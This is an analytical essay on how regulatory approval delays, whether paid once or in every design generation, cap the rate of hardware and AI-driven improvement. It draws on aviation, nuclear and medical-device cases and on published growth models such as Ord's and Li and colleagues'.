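# How certification delay repeated in every hardware generation limits the rate of improvement

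## When an approval delay is paid once and when it is paid in every generation

Aircraft, nuclear reactors and many medical devices cannot enter service until a regulator has approved their design. The *approval lag* is the time from a finished design to permission to use it, including any tests run only to obtain that permission. For a single product, the lag postpones sales. When engineers build each version of a machine on the one before, the lag may also slow the whole line's improvement. That depends on whether the makers have to wait through the lag again for every version.

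Suppose the makers of a machine can double its output with each redesign, a redesign takes one year, and approval takes five. If the regulator examines the new class of machine once, for five years, and then lets the makers use each improved version as soon as they finish it, output then doubles every year, as it would with no regulator, but stays five doublings behind, or 32 times lower at any given date. If every version needs its own five-year approval, and nobody can begin the next version until the last one is in use, output doubles only once every six years.

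| Years from the start | Output with no approval lag | Output after a single five-year wait | Output with a five-year wait for every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 128 | 4 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 8,192 | 8 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 33.6 million | 32 |

At year six nobody could tell the two delayed histories apart. By year 30 a factor of about a million lies between them.

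Economists would call the effect of the single wait a level effect and that of the repeated wait a growth effect. A level effect can be large. Marginal Revolution's *Level effects vs. growth rate effects* (2015) gives the example of China, where catch-up growth raised output per person from $955 in 2000 to $7,594 in 2014, still only 15% of the American level. The figure of 32 assumes steady growth. *Catchup growth technical note* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models economies that trail the leaders by a fixed number of years while growth speeds up, so that the same lag leaves them behind by a larger factor at each later date. If the doubling time fell from a year to three months, five years would hold twenty doublings instead of five, and the machine that had waited once would be behind by a factor of about a million rather than 32. It would still be growing as fast as its rival had five years earlier,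 unlike a machine that had to wait in every generation.

### Terms

*Certification* is formal permission, from a regulator or a body acting for it, to build, sell or use a design. For example, in July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for new airplanes, under a programme in which authorised organisations do certification work for the agency. *Qualification* is a customer's or manufacturer's own testing before it accepts a new tool or process, with no government certificate involved. A chipmaker qualifies a new machine when it tests it for months before using it in production. Waiting for qualification can slow the improvement of a line of machines as much as waiting for certification, but a legislature cannot abolish it.

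A *design generation* is one improved version of a machine, from the start of its design to its use. The *generation time* (T) is the time from one usable generation to the next. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, applies it to machines that help design their successors. If design, building and approval don't overlap, T is the design and build time (B) plus the approval lag (L). In the example above, T is one year plus five, or six years.

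The *gain per generation* (g) is the factor by which the chosen measure of performance rises from one generation to the next, and the *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a generation takes six years, performance doubles every six years with a gain of two and every three years with a gain of four. The *growth rate* (r) expresses the same growth as a continuous yearly rate, so the doubling time is 0.69/r years. As Forethought points out, doubling time alone doesn't show how long each loop takes: a quantity that doubles every one-second loop and one that quadruples every two-second loop both have a doubling time of one second. An approval lag lengthens the loop, so we need a separate term for its length.

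Improvement also differs from *copying*, which means making more units of an approved design. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on robots that build robots, treats the two separately. With unchanged technology, the robot population grows at a constant rate, and the note tentatively estimates that the first doubling takes about a year. Better robot designs then raise the growth rate. If a regulator held every new robot model for five years, factories could keep making the old model, so the delay would hold back only design improvement. Lastly, a *derivative design* is a changed version of an approved design, and the regulator reviews mainly the changes.

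### What the next generation needs from the last

The same five-year approval lag can delay a hardware line once or in every generation, depending on what the makers of the next generation need from the last one and whether they can get it before approval. If they cannot, the line shows *serial dependence*, meaning that work on the next generation cannot proceed until the previous one is approved and in use. If they can, they may *overlap* their work, developing several generations at once, so that new versions appear more often than once per generation time.

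Sometimes engineers need the current machine itself as a tool for building the next one. Robots that build better robots are the clearest example. Suppose a regulator must approve each robot model before it may work in a factory, and only the second model has hands precise enough to assemble the third. Even with complete drawings of the third model and ample money, the engineers must wait until the second is approved. But if the law forbids only the sale of unapproved machines, the maker can avoid this wait by using a prototype of the second model in its own plant to build the third.

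A new machine can also need an approved one as a component. FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines* explains that an American engine maker first obtains a type certificate, the approval of a design, for the engine alone, and that the engine must then satisfy the installation requirements of the aircraft that will carry it. For the smaller class of helicopters, eCFR's *§ 27.903 Engines* requires every engine to have an approved type certificate. So the aircraft cannot be approved before the engine. But its designers can work on the rest of the aircraft in the meantime, and the two approval programmes commonly run side by side, although American and European officials complained in the *Report of the Engine/Aircraft Certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the programmes depended on each other and were poorly aligned. Waiting for a component's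 approval therefore delays the end of the next project more than its beginning. The delay recurs only if the next engine in turn needs this particular aircraft, which it seldom does.

Dependence on operating data is harder to remove, because the data do not exist until somebody has used the machine. American rules keep twin-engined airliners within an hour's flying time of an adequate airport unless the FAA authorises more. One route to that authorisation, in the FAA's *Appendix K*, requires the world fleet of the same airplane and engine to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours first, though the agency may accept fewer. To fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, the engines must normally show no more than 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. At that rate one expects five shutdowns in 250,000 hours but only 0.2 in 10,000, so a clean record over 10,000 hours would prove very little. Thirty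 twin-engined aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would need about a year to collect the required hours, and sixty would need half as long. According to FAA (2003), permission for 180 minutes also normally followed at least one year of reliable flying at 120 minutes, and a larger fleet did not shorten that year.

Boeing asked to skip this stage for its 777. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) acknowledged that airline service had historically been needed to find problems that certification missed, but granted the request with conditions. Boeing had to design the engines against in-flight shutdowns, correct the known faults of earlier aircraft, run an engine through 3,000 cycles and a complete airplane through 1,000, show failure rates like those of aircraft already approved, and track and fix every relevant problem. The agency's main evidence was that 99% of the problems behind in-flight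 shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles. The FAA overruled two commenters who objected to approval without service experience, one of whom wanted 20,000 engine-hours first for engines derived from existing technology and 50,000 for new ones.

This case shows that a regulator can replace a demand for operating data with a test of fixed length, at least where long experience has revealed how soon faults appear. The 250,000 hours delay a wider permission for the same aircraft. A new aircraft still depends on older ones because their known faults must be corrected, but a manufacturer with older types in service already has much of the information about those faults. The data that the next generation needs may therefore come from the generation before the latest one. Some revisions, however, can be written only after the latest machines have been built and operated. For example, Westinghouse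 has applied to renew and update the certification of its AP1000 reactor with construction and operating experience from two units at the Vogtle plant, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The situation is different when the next generation needs only design knowledge. Westinghouse applied for certification of an earlier reactor, the AP600, in June 1992, and the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed their review in September 1998 (Travers 1999, *Final Rule*). The company submitted the larger AP1000 to the NRC in March 2002. Modern Power Systems reported that the draft safety report arrived after a record 15 months, which Westinghouse attributed partly to the similarity between the two designs. The 15 months can't be compared with the AP600's six years, because a draft report is well short of a certificate. But although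 no AP600 was ever built, the engineers and reviewers carried their knowledge of it over to the AP1000.

Engineers can use their drawings, calculations and test results as soon as they finish them, without waiting for the regulator. In the doubling example, a team that needs only these to design the next version can complete its designs in years one, two and three and receive approvals in years six, seven and eight. Each version waits the full five years, but output still doubles every year, and the figures match those for the single wait in the table. The number of applications a maker files is therefore a poor guide to whether the delay is added once or in every generation.

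Overlapping the reviews in this way requires enough reviewers to handle five designs at once. Engineers also have to build on designs that the regulator has not yet accepted. If a fault is found in the fifth year of the first review, every later version may have inherited it. A firm that fears this may choose to wait even though nothing requires it to.

The last possibility is that the makers need only the revenue. Boom Supersonic (2025), which is developing an airliner called Overture, announced that it would sell gas turbines to data centres and use the income to pay for the airliner's certification and delivery. A $300 million investment round is to cover development of the airliner's engine, which shares its core technology with the turbines. If a firm must sell one machine to pay for the next, any delay in approving the first holds up the second, unless an investor or a lender advances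 the money. Boom also expects the turbines to supply reliability data for the engine. An investor can pay for more test engines, but they must still be run for many hours to produce that data.

Most machines will need some of each. The useful question for each machine is which necessary input arrives last, and whether the makers can get it, or an acceptable substitute, before the regulator decides.

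### Review time, test time and queues

People who complain about slow approval may mean review time, test time or queue time. Review time is the time officials spend examining an application and getting answers to their questions. Test time is the time a physical trial takes. Much of it would be necessary even without a regulator, since a sensible engine maker runs an engine before selling it. Tests the maker would run anyway count as design and build time, and only tests run to get permission count towards the approval lag. Queue time is the time an application waits because the people who should read it are busy with others.

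The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must calculate how long regulation kept a medical device off the market, because the answer affects how far the device's patent may be extended. Its figures roughly divide that time into a testing phase, from the start of the clinical investigation to the application, and an approval phase, from the application to permission to market. For Medtronic's CoreValve heart valve, the FDA counted 1,194 days, of which 1,017 were in the testing phase. PolicyRisk's *FDA Clocks Patent Time for LIMFLOW Medical Gadget* (2026) reports 2,022 days of testing and 315 of approval for a device named LimFlow. Testing took about 85% of the time in both cases. If the FDA had approved CoreValve on the day it received the application, patients would have had the valve 177 days earlier.

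Two devices are too few to generalize from, and the FDA's phases do not match the three kinds of delay. The testing phase includes finding patients and preparing the application as well as the trial itself, and the maker would have wanted some sort of trial anyway. The approval phase combines the time reviewers spend reading the application with the time it waits to be read. Still, the figures suggest that a reform aimed only at the reviewers may leave most of the total time unchanged.

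Extra staff can reduce an approval delay most when the delay comes from a queue. Suppose an agency can complete ten reviews a year and receives twelve applications. The backlog grows by two a year, so after ten years a new applicant is behind twenty others and waits two years for a review to begin. Hiring enough reviewers to complete twenty a year would clear that backlog in two and a half years, and new applicants would then hardly wait at all. More staff may also shorten the review itself a little, by dividing an application among specialists, but they can't shorten the 3,000-cycle engine test. Boeing could not have finished that test sooner by running 3,000 engines for one cycle each, because it is meant to reveal what wear does to a single engine. Adding machines accumulates fleet hours faster but doesn't speed up an endurance test, so the approval lag can't be shorter than the time that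 test takes.

Poor tools can cause a queue, just as a shortage of people can. JDA Solutions' *TC process merits faster processing; AI can help with speed*, a blog post by an aviation consultancy, describes the FAA's reliance on spreadsheets and paper documents as a core issue in its recent delays. It also cites other causes, including licensing disputes and engineering trouble inside the companies. Meanwhile, Boeing, Airbus and the large engine makers are using AI to speed up development.

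### Faster design, unchanged approval

That contrast has made the question pressing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, with the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough and smaller ones where research needs slow or expensive experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders. A regulator's tests are a form of checking that the designer cannot skip.

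Forecasts of fast hardware progress do not always count approval delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives each of its feedback loops a time lag: about three months to train a new AI system, many months to bring better chip technology into production, and years to build a new chip factory. But its estimates of whether progress would accelerate explicitly exclude human bottlenecks such as regulation. Medicine provides some evidence of how long such bottlenecks last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI coding assistants came into wide use within one to four years of release, whereas medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs three to five more years for approval, integration into clinics and the training of physicians. That range combines all three steps, so it does not show how much of the delay is due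 to approval, or that each new medical system must wait for the previous one.

AI may shorten approval too. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) addresses the documents that certification requires, and preparing these could plausibly take days instead of months. AI is less likely to shorten the tests. JetZero is using AI to design an airliner whose wing and body form a single shape, and JDA Solutions, in *BWB and AI*, expects the FAA to apply the same safety and validation requirements to AI-assisted designs as to those of human engineers.

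If AI cut the time to design and build a machine from five years to six months but approval still took five years, the effect on the pace of improvement would depend on what each design needs from the last. Under serial dependence, where work on the next machine can't start until the last one is approved, a generation would take five and a half years instead of ten, so a tenfold gain in design speed would less than double the pace of improvement. If the next design needed only knowledge of the last, new versions could appear every six months, though each would be five years old by the time it was approved. The regulator would then receive ten applications every five years instead of one.

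## The arithmetic of a repeated delay

If each machine must wait for the previous one to be approved, we can use a short formula to calculate how much the pace of improvement can increase when design gets faster. The machine figures below are illustrative calculations that use round numbers for the lag and the gain, and they do not describe any actual industry.

### A ceiling on the growth rate

Suppose that each generation multiplies performance by g and takes T years. In t years there is time for t/T generations, so performance grows by a factor of g^(t/T). A quantity that compounds continuously at a yearly rate r grows over the same period by e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. The two agree at the end of every generation if

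r = ln g / T

where ln g, the natural logarithm of g, is the power to which one must raise e to get g. Under serial dependence nothing overlaps, so T is the design and build time plus the approval lag:

r = ln g / (B + L)

Better tools reduce the design time B, but B cannot fall below zero. For a given gain g per generation, the rate of improvement r therefore stays below ln g / L, where L is the certification delay, however fast design becomes.

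If each hardware generation brings a twofold improvement and certification takes five years, cutting the design and build time from a year to five weeks shortens the doubling time only from six years to 5.1. A firm that already designs and builds each generation in six months would speed up its progress by only 5% if it halved that time, but by 22% if certification took four years instead of five.

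The upper limit on the growth rate equals the reciprocal of the lag only when ln g equals one, which means a gain of about 2.7 per generation. For a lag of five years, that limit is 20% a year. The table gives the limits for other gains with the same lag and B close to zero.

| Gain per generation | Upper limit on the continuous growth rate | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.6% a year | 19 years |
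| 2 | 14% a year | 5 years |
| 2.7 | 20% a year | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 46% a year | 1.5 years |

To forecast the rate of improvement, the gain from each generation matters as much as the lag, and the size of that gain depends on the measure used. If a redesign cuts a machine's failures from 2% of its tasks to 1%, the average time between failures doubles, but the success rate rises only from 98% to 99%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same problem with measures of AI capability, some of which can rise without limit while others approach 100%.

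Population biologists and epidemiologists use the same formula. In an epidemic, the reproduction number R is the number of people a typical case infects, and the generation interval is the time between one infection and the next. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show that R = e^(rT) when every interval has the same length T, so the growth rate r is ln R / T. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies the relation to two viruses in the Netherlands. For the 1918 influenza, Wallinga and Lipsitch combined a growth rate of 0.20 a day in American cities with an average interval of 2.85 days in Japanese households, and obtained an R of at most 1.77. If each case had infected as many people but taken twice as long to do so, the epidemic would have grown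 at half the rate. Certification delay slows hardware improvement in the same way, by lengthening the interval between generations without changing the gain from each one.

The analogy with an epidemic fails when the intervals between generations vary. Variation speeds up an epidemic, because people infected early soon infect others, and these extra cases more than make up for the late ones. In a single line of machines, each generation follows the last, so a two-year generation and a ten-year one together take as long as two six-year generations. But if several firms seek approval for similar machines, and all of them may build on whichever is approved first, the rate of improvement depends on the quickest approvals. The average lag would then overstate the effect of the delay.

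### Larger steps

The ceiling is calculated for a fixed gain per generation, but a long lag gives firms a reason to aim for a larger one. Suppose that the number of doublings in a generation rises with the square root of the time spent on design, so that one year yields one doubling and four years yield two. With no lag, a firm would do best to release small improvements as often as it could. With a lag of five years, the best design time is also five years, which brings 2.2 doublings every ten years, or one every 4.5 years. One-year designs would bring one doubling every six years.

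Faster design then helps much more than the ceiling suggests. If AI made design work ten times as fast, engineers could do fifty years' worth of it in five. That would yield about seven doublings per generation, and performance would double every 1.4 years despite the lag. A firm that instead used the speedup to finish its one-year designs in five weeks would still wait 5.1 years for each doubling. Returns to design effort probably would not hold up so well, since the engineers would have to make many changes at once without seeing any of them in service. The regulator might also take longer over a bigger change.

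If each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last, growth can be faster than exponential even though every generation takes the same time. With gains of 2, 4, 16 and 256 in four successive five-year generations, performance would rise 32,768-fold in 20 years. Ord shows that capability can become infinite by a particular date, as it does in some models of AI progress, only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. A minimum generation time rules this out. Growth then eventually becomes exponential if each generation brings the same proportional gain, or linear if each adds a fixed amount.

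In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, which Ord recounts, computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of their speed halves the time that the next doubling takes. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling also requires a five-year approval, the first takes seven years, three years longer than the original model needs to reach infinite speed. The next three take 6, 5.5 and 5.25 years, and the time per doubling approaches five years.

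### Continuous improvement with a fixed delay

Some machines improve through a stream of small changes and have no clear generations. Let x(t) be the performance of the newest design at time t. Suppose that engineers may work only with approved machines, whose designs are at least L years old, and that the speed of improvement is proportional to the performance of the best of these. Then

x'(t) = a x(t − L)

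where x'(t) is the yearly increase in performance at time t, and the constant a is the increase that an approved machine of performance one makes possible each year. Without a lag, performance would simply grow at the rate a.

For example, suppose a is 1 per year, the lag is five years, and all machines at the start have a performance of 1. For the first five years the engineers have only these machines, so performance rises by 1 a year and reaches 6. Over the next five years they gradually receive the machines designed in the first five, and performance reaches 23.5. It reaches 87 in year 15 and 326 in year 20, compared with 485 million in year 20 without the lag. The factor by which performance grows every five years settles near 3.8.

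To find the long-run rate, one tries a solution of the form x(t) = e^(rt). The equation then requires that r = a e^(−rL), or, after multiplying both sides by L e^(rL),

rL e^(rL) = aL

The unknown r stands both in front of the exponential and inside it, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. Mathematicians use the Lambert function for such cases. For a positive number z, W(z) is the number w for which w e^w = z. Thus W(2.718) is 1, because 1 × e^1 is 2.718. The equation above then gives rL = W(aL), so

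r = W(aL) / L

*Transient Reviving Dynamics with an Exact Solution for Delay Differential Equations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2023) gives the general solution, which adds infinitely many terms to this one. Those terms oscillate, and their sizes depend on the history of x before the start. When a is positive, the term with the rate given here outgrows all the others, so it determines the long-run doubling time. The equation also appears outside engineering. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) uses the Lambert function for several interacting quantities that share one delay, and *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) reviews economic models with the same kind of delay between investment and output.

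With a lag of five years, the formula gives these results:

| a (per year) | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with a five-year lag | Factor of growth in five years, with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 2.6 years | 3.8 |
| 10 | 25 days | 1.2 years | 17 |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 0.74 years | 107 |

In this model, a hundredfold increase in a raises the growth rate only 3.5 times. Any growth rate is still possible if a is large enough, so the doubling time has no fixed minimum, but it falls slowly. It is 0.52 years at a = 1,000 and 0.27 years at a = 1,000,000.

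The last column of the table shows why these results differ from the earlier ceiling. The growth rate is still ln g / L, where g is the gain over one lag period, but in the delay equation faster design increases g. With a fixed gain, faster engineers finish a step of a given size sooner and then have to wait, whereas in the delay equation they keep improving the design throughout the wait, using the approved machines they have. Whether a lag sets a hard limit therefore depends on how much engineers can improve designs using old machines when they have much more design labour. At a = 100, they would have to improve performance 107-fold in five years with machines designed at least five years before. That seems optimistic for anything that engineers must test physically, so the fixed gain is probably the better guide there. The delay equation may be closer for machines that designers can simulate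 accurately.

The result also assumes that every machine waits exactly five years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models investment delays that vary widely around their average, and estimates that they would cut economic growth to roughly 60% of what it would be without delays. If approval lags averaged five years but varied in the same way, a = 100 would give a doubling time of about two months instead of nine, because a few designs would be approved almost immediately and the engineers could build on those. A guaranteed minimum wait therefore slows growth much more than an average wait of the same length.

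### Overlapping versions

Most machines depend partly on their last approved predecessor. Suppose a new version appears every s years. Its designers start partly from the previous version, which the regulator is still reviewing, and partly from the last approved machine, whose design is L years old. Let q be the share of each gain that depends on the approved machine.

One can make this exact by counting performance in doublings. A new version stands one gain above a weighted average of two earlier levels, with weight 1 − q on the version of s years ago and weight q on the design of L years ago. If the level rises steadily, that average is the level of (1 − q)s + qL years ago. One gain therefore takes that long, and the effective generation time is

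T = (1 − q)s + qL

with r = ln g / T as before. This treats the design work that follows an approval as too short to matter. If it takes B years, B + L replaces L.

With a gain of two, a new version every two years and a lag of six years, the regulator has three designs under review at any time. Performance doubles every two years if q is zero, every four years if q is 0.5 and every six years if q is one. When q is one, buyers still see a new version every two years, but each rests on a design six years older, so the frequency of releases does not show how fast performance is improving. Faster design can shorten s but not the lag term. If versions appeared almost continuously and half of each gain still depended on an approved machine, performance would double every three years.

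Reactor physicists average short and long intervals in the same way. Most neutrons in a chain reaction appear at once when an atom splits, but a small share appear seconds later, as the fragments decay. *Generation Time*, a section of a reactor-physics handbook from the US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993), gives an example in which the ordinary neutrons take 0.00005 seconds to produce the next generation and the delayed ones take 12.5 seconds. Only 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, but they raise the average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times that of the ordinary neutrons alone, which gives operators time to control the reactor.

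The average is a good guide only when growth is slow. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the delayed neutrons limit how fast the reaction grows as long as each generation of neutrons is less than about 0.7% larger than the one before. Above that, the ordinary neutrons can keep the reaction growing on their own, and their shorter generation time determines how fast power rises.

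Similarly, a regulator can slow a line of machines only so much if the machines' two sources of progress can replace each other. Suppose that a new version's performance is twice the weighted average of the two earlier versions' performances, rather than being calculated from their levels in doublings. If q is 0.25 and a version appears every two years, the unapproved designs alone multiply performance by 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, every two years. Performance therefore doubles at least once every 3.4 years, even if the regulator never approves anything. With a lag of six years, the doubling time is 2.7 years if the sources can replace each other and 3 years if the formula for T holds. With a lag of 60 years, the doubling times are 3.4 and 16.5 years.

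Dependence can also be stricter than the overlap formula assumes. If a new robot needs an approved predecessor only for its final assembly, that step may account for a small part of the gain, but the robot cannot be built without it. The whole line must then wait for approval, and the generation time is the full lag however small the share. The formula therefore applies only if engineers could do without the approved machine at some loss of performance.

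### Copying and improving

The calculations so far track the performance of one machine. For machines that build machines, the number in use may matter more, and a delay in approving new designs affects that number quite differently. Suppose that approved robots double in number every year by building copies of themselves, roughly the pace that *The Industrial Explosion* estimates for the first doubling. Suppose also that a better model is approved every five years, that each new model halves the doubling time, and that the existing robots switch to building it at once.

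The first five years then contain 5 doublings, the next five contain 10, and the five after that contain 20. That makes 35 doublings in 15 years, a factor of about 34 billion. By the last five years the robots double every three months, even though every new model has waited five years for approval. The earlier ceiling, applied to the number of robots with a gain of two, would have allowed only three doublings. In this case the lag limits how fast the doubling time falls, not the doubling time itself. If the regulator approved a better model every year instead, the first five years would contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 doublings, or 31 instead of 5. Limits on materials, energy and space would stop such growth long before the end of either calculation, but the lag would affect how soon growth reached those limits.

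The switch to the new model may be slow, and a slow switch greatly delays its benefit. If the old robots cannot build the new model, it must multiply from a single unit. At the end of year five there are 32 old robots for each one at the start, and they continue to double every year. The new robots double every six months, but starting from one, they need another five years to match the number of old ones. Most of the benefit of the second model then arrives after the third is approved.

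The result changes again if each copy needs its own approval before it may work, as each nuclear plant needs a licence for its own site. A finished robot then stands idle for five years before it can build others, so the delay recurs in every round of copying. The number of working robots follows the delay equation, with a = 0.69 for robots that would otherwise double every year, and the doubling time becomes 3.1 years. If each new model again doubles the speed of building, the doubling time falls to 2.3 and then 1.8 years. If we ignore the period of adjustment after each change of model, the three five-year periods compare as follows.

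| Period | Doublings if only the design needs approval | Doublings if every copy needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Years 10 to 15 | 20 | 2.8 |

If every copy needs approval, the number of working robots grows about a hundredfold in 15 years instead of 34 billion-fold. Approval slows growth in this way only where approved copies are needed to make more copies. Reactors do not build other reactors, so a five-year licensing process for each plant delays its opening by five years but does not change the fleet's growth rate, provided the makers have the money and factories to start new plants without waiting for earlier ones.

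If every copy needs approval, the regulator's work also grows with the number of machines. The calculation assumes that the regulator can handle any number of applications in five years, so its capacity must double as often as the number of robots does. If it can approve only 1,000 robots a year, then once applications exceed that rate, the working fleet grows by 1,000 a year instead of doubling, and the queue for approval lengthens.

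## Published growth models that contain a delay

Several published models of economic growth and AI progress include a delay between an improvement and its effect. The delay usually represents the time needed to train an AI system, invest money or build a factory. None of the models calculates the effect of the time a regulator takes to approve a design. They are still relevant to approval, because a five-year wait before a machine can be used delays its successors equally whether the cause is construction or approval.

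### When growth can reach infinity

Many models of AI progress treat improvement as continuous. If capability starts at 1 and always rises at a yearly rate equal to its own square, for example, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. Modellers take this as a sign that the model will stop fitting reality before then. Ord examines what changes when improvement comes in steps. He uses what he calls a time-embedded difference equation, which combines a list of capabilities, each calculated from the one before, with a list of the times that each step takes. If each generation adds the square of its capability to the next, the capabilities begin 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. They grow very fast but remain finite at every step, and with one generation a year it takes four years to reach 1,806.

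Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by some date only if two conditions hold. The infinitely many generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must eventually pass every level if the generations continue. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times have no finite total, so capability stays finite at every date, however much each generation multiplies it. If the times shrink slightly faster, with the nth generation taking 1/n^1.01 years, they add up to about 101 years. Capability then becomes infinite at the end of that time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

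An approval lag of five years in every generation violates the Zeno condition, since n generations take at least 5n years. Ord does not discuss approval, but he lists enforced pauses at set capability levels among the possible restrictions on self-improving AI, and a pause in every generation would have the same effect as an approval lag. Even without such restrictions, he expects a minimum generation time for technical reasons. An AI model might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking lithography could take decades.

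He thinks a plausible course would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI took over the work, generations would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate. It would level off only when capability approached its limits. A certification delay would end the acceleration early, assuming that the gain from each generation stayed the same.

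Ord's formula for the doubling time shows how much depends on that last assumption:

doubling time = T / log₂ g

where log₂ g is the number of doublings in one generation. In the earlier example of five-year generations with gains of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from five years to 2.5 years, 15 months and 7.5 months. If the gains kept growing like this, the doubling time would approach zero although every generation still took five years. A fixed approval lag therefore sets a minimum doubling time only if there is also a limit to the gain. The short doubling times are also averages over a long wait. Users would see no improvement at all for five years and then a 256-fold jump.

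Ord warns that nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether it is heading for infinity, because later generations may behave differently from earlier ones. A lasting minimum generation time would rule out such runaway growth without any need for measurement. Progress could still be fast, and Ord points out that a steady tenfold speedup of AI research could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated further.

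### Acceleration with a fixed delay

A fixed delay also rules out infinite growth when improvement is continuous. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove this for a model in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software. If L is the time it takes to deploy a new system, the quality of the software, A, rises at the rate

A'(t) = c A(t)^(1−β) × [k A(t − L)]^λ

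The second factor is the research labour, which comes only from systems that have already been deployed. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c and k are constants. The *returns ratio*, λ/β, matters most. If it is above one, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

Li and colleagues use a returns ratio, λ/β, of 1.386, based on central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β in a working paper by Chan and colleagues. They assume that software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. Without a deployment delay, quality in the model becomes infinite after 16.65 months, but with any fixed delay, however short, it stays finite at every date. The proof divides time into steps as long as the delay, L. During the first step, all the research labour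 comes from systems that existed at the start, so quality can rise only by a finite amount. The systems developed in that step supply the labour for the next, so the rise is finite again, and the same holds for every later step.

Growth still accelerates with a returns ratio above one, because the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by that ratio in every period of length L. For a delay of three months, Li and colleagues calculate that log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Doubling a logarithm means squaring the number, so software that had become a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better after another 6.4. If the ratio were exactly one, the model would reduce to the delay equation of the previous section, with A^β in place of performance, and growth would settle into an exponential.

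In the long run, the time log A takes to double is proportional to the delay. Five years is twenty times as long as three months, so log A would double about every 10.6 years. For the early years, a direct calculation with the same starting values and a five-year delay gives software that is about 10 times as good after five years, 115 times after ten and 2,100 times after fifteen. The gain in each five-year period rises from a factor of 10 to 11 and then 18, so software's average doubling time falls from 1.5 years to 1.2. The delay turns growth that would have become infinite within a year and a half into an acceleration that takes decades.

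Removing some of the workforce has a much weaker effect. If half of the AI researchers permanently did other work, the rest would still reach infinite quality, but after 44 months instead of 17.

Li and colleagues warn that their theorem does not cover systems with an additional feedback channel that has no delay. By the same figure, if half of the research labour could come from the newest systems immediately, that half alone would make quality infinite within 44 months, however long the other half had to wait. If only a tenth escaped the delay, it would take at most 35 years. A rule that forbade the sale of unapproved machines but let their makers use them in their own laboratories and factories would leave such a channel open. The theorem therefore applies to approval only if nobody can use a new machine to develop its successor before the regulator has decided.

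The paper is mainly about a version of the model in which ideas arrive at random times. A fixed delay prevents infinite growth in this version too, but the long-run pace of growth is still an open question. The paper presents its figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

### Delays that vary

In practice some projects take effect sooner than others. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, has a short appendix on how this variation affects an economy that reinvests part of its output. Without a delay, output would grow at a constant rate a, which is the share of output reinvested times the yearly output per dollar of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu then add a delay by making each month's investment an average of past savings, weighted toward recent months. If the average delay is five years, 18% of the money saved today takes effect within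 a year, and 14% takes more than ten years.

If L is the average delay, their formula for the growth rate amounts to

r = a / (1 + rL)

When the average delay equals 1/a, growth falls to 62% of its rate without delays. A fixed delay of the same length would reduce it to 57% of that rate. For an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year, 1/a is 3.3 years.

The difference arises because the economy grows during the delay. At a growth rate r, the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(rL) L years ago. With a fixed delay of L years, that smaller economy paid for all the capital that comes into use today. If delays vary, some of the capital was paid for last month, by an economy nearly as large as today's, and this more than makes up for the investments that arrive late. The advantage is larger when the economy grows faster. The following table gives doubling times for both kinds of delay.

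| Doubling time without a delay | With a fixed five-year delay | With varying delays that average five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 4 months | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 13 days | 1 year | 4 months |

Most approval processes probably fall between the two columns, since even the simplest application needs some minimum time. If every project waited at least three years, plus a variable period that averages two years, the doubling time in the last row of the table would be 11 months, much closer to the result for a fixed delay.

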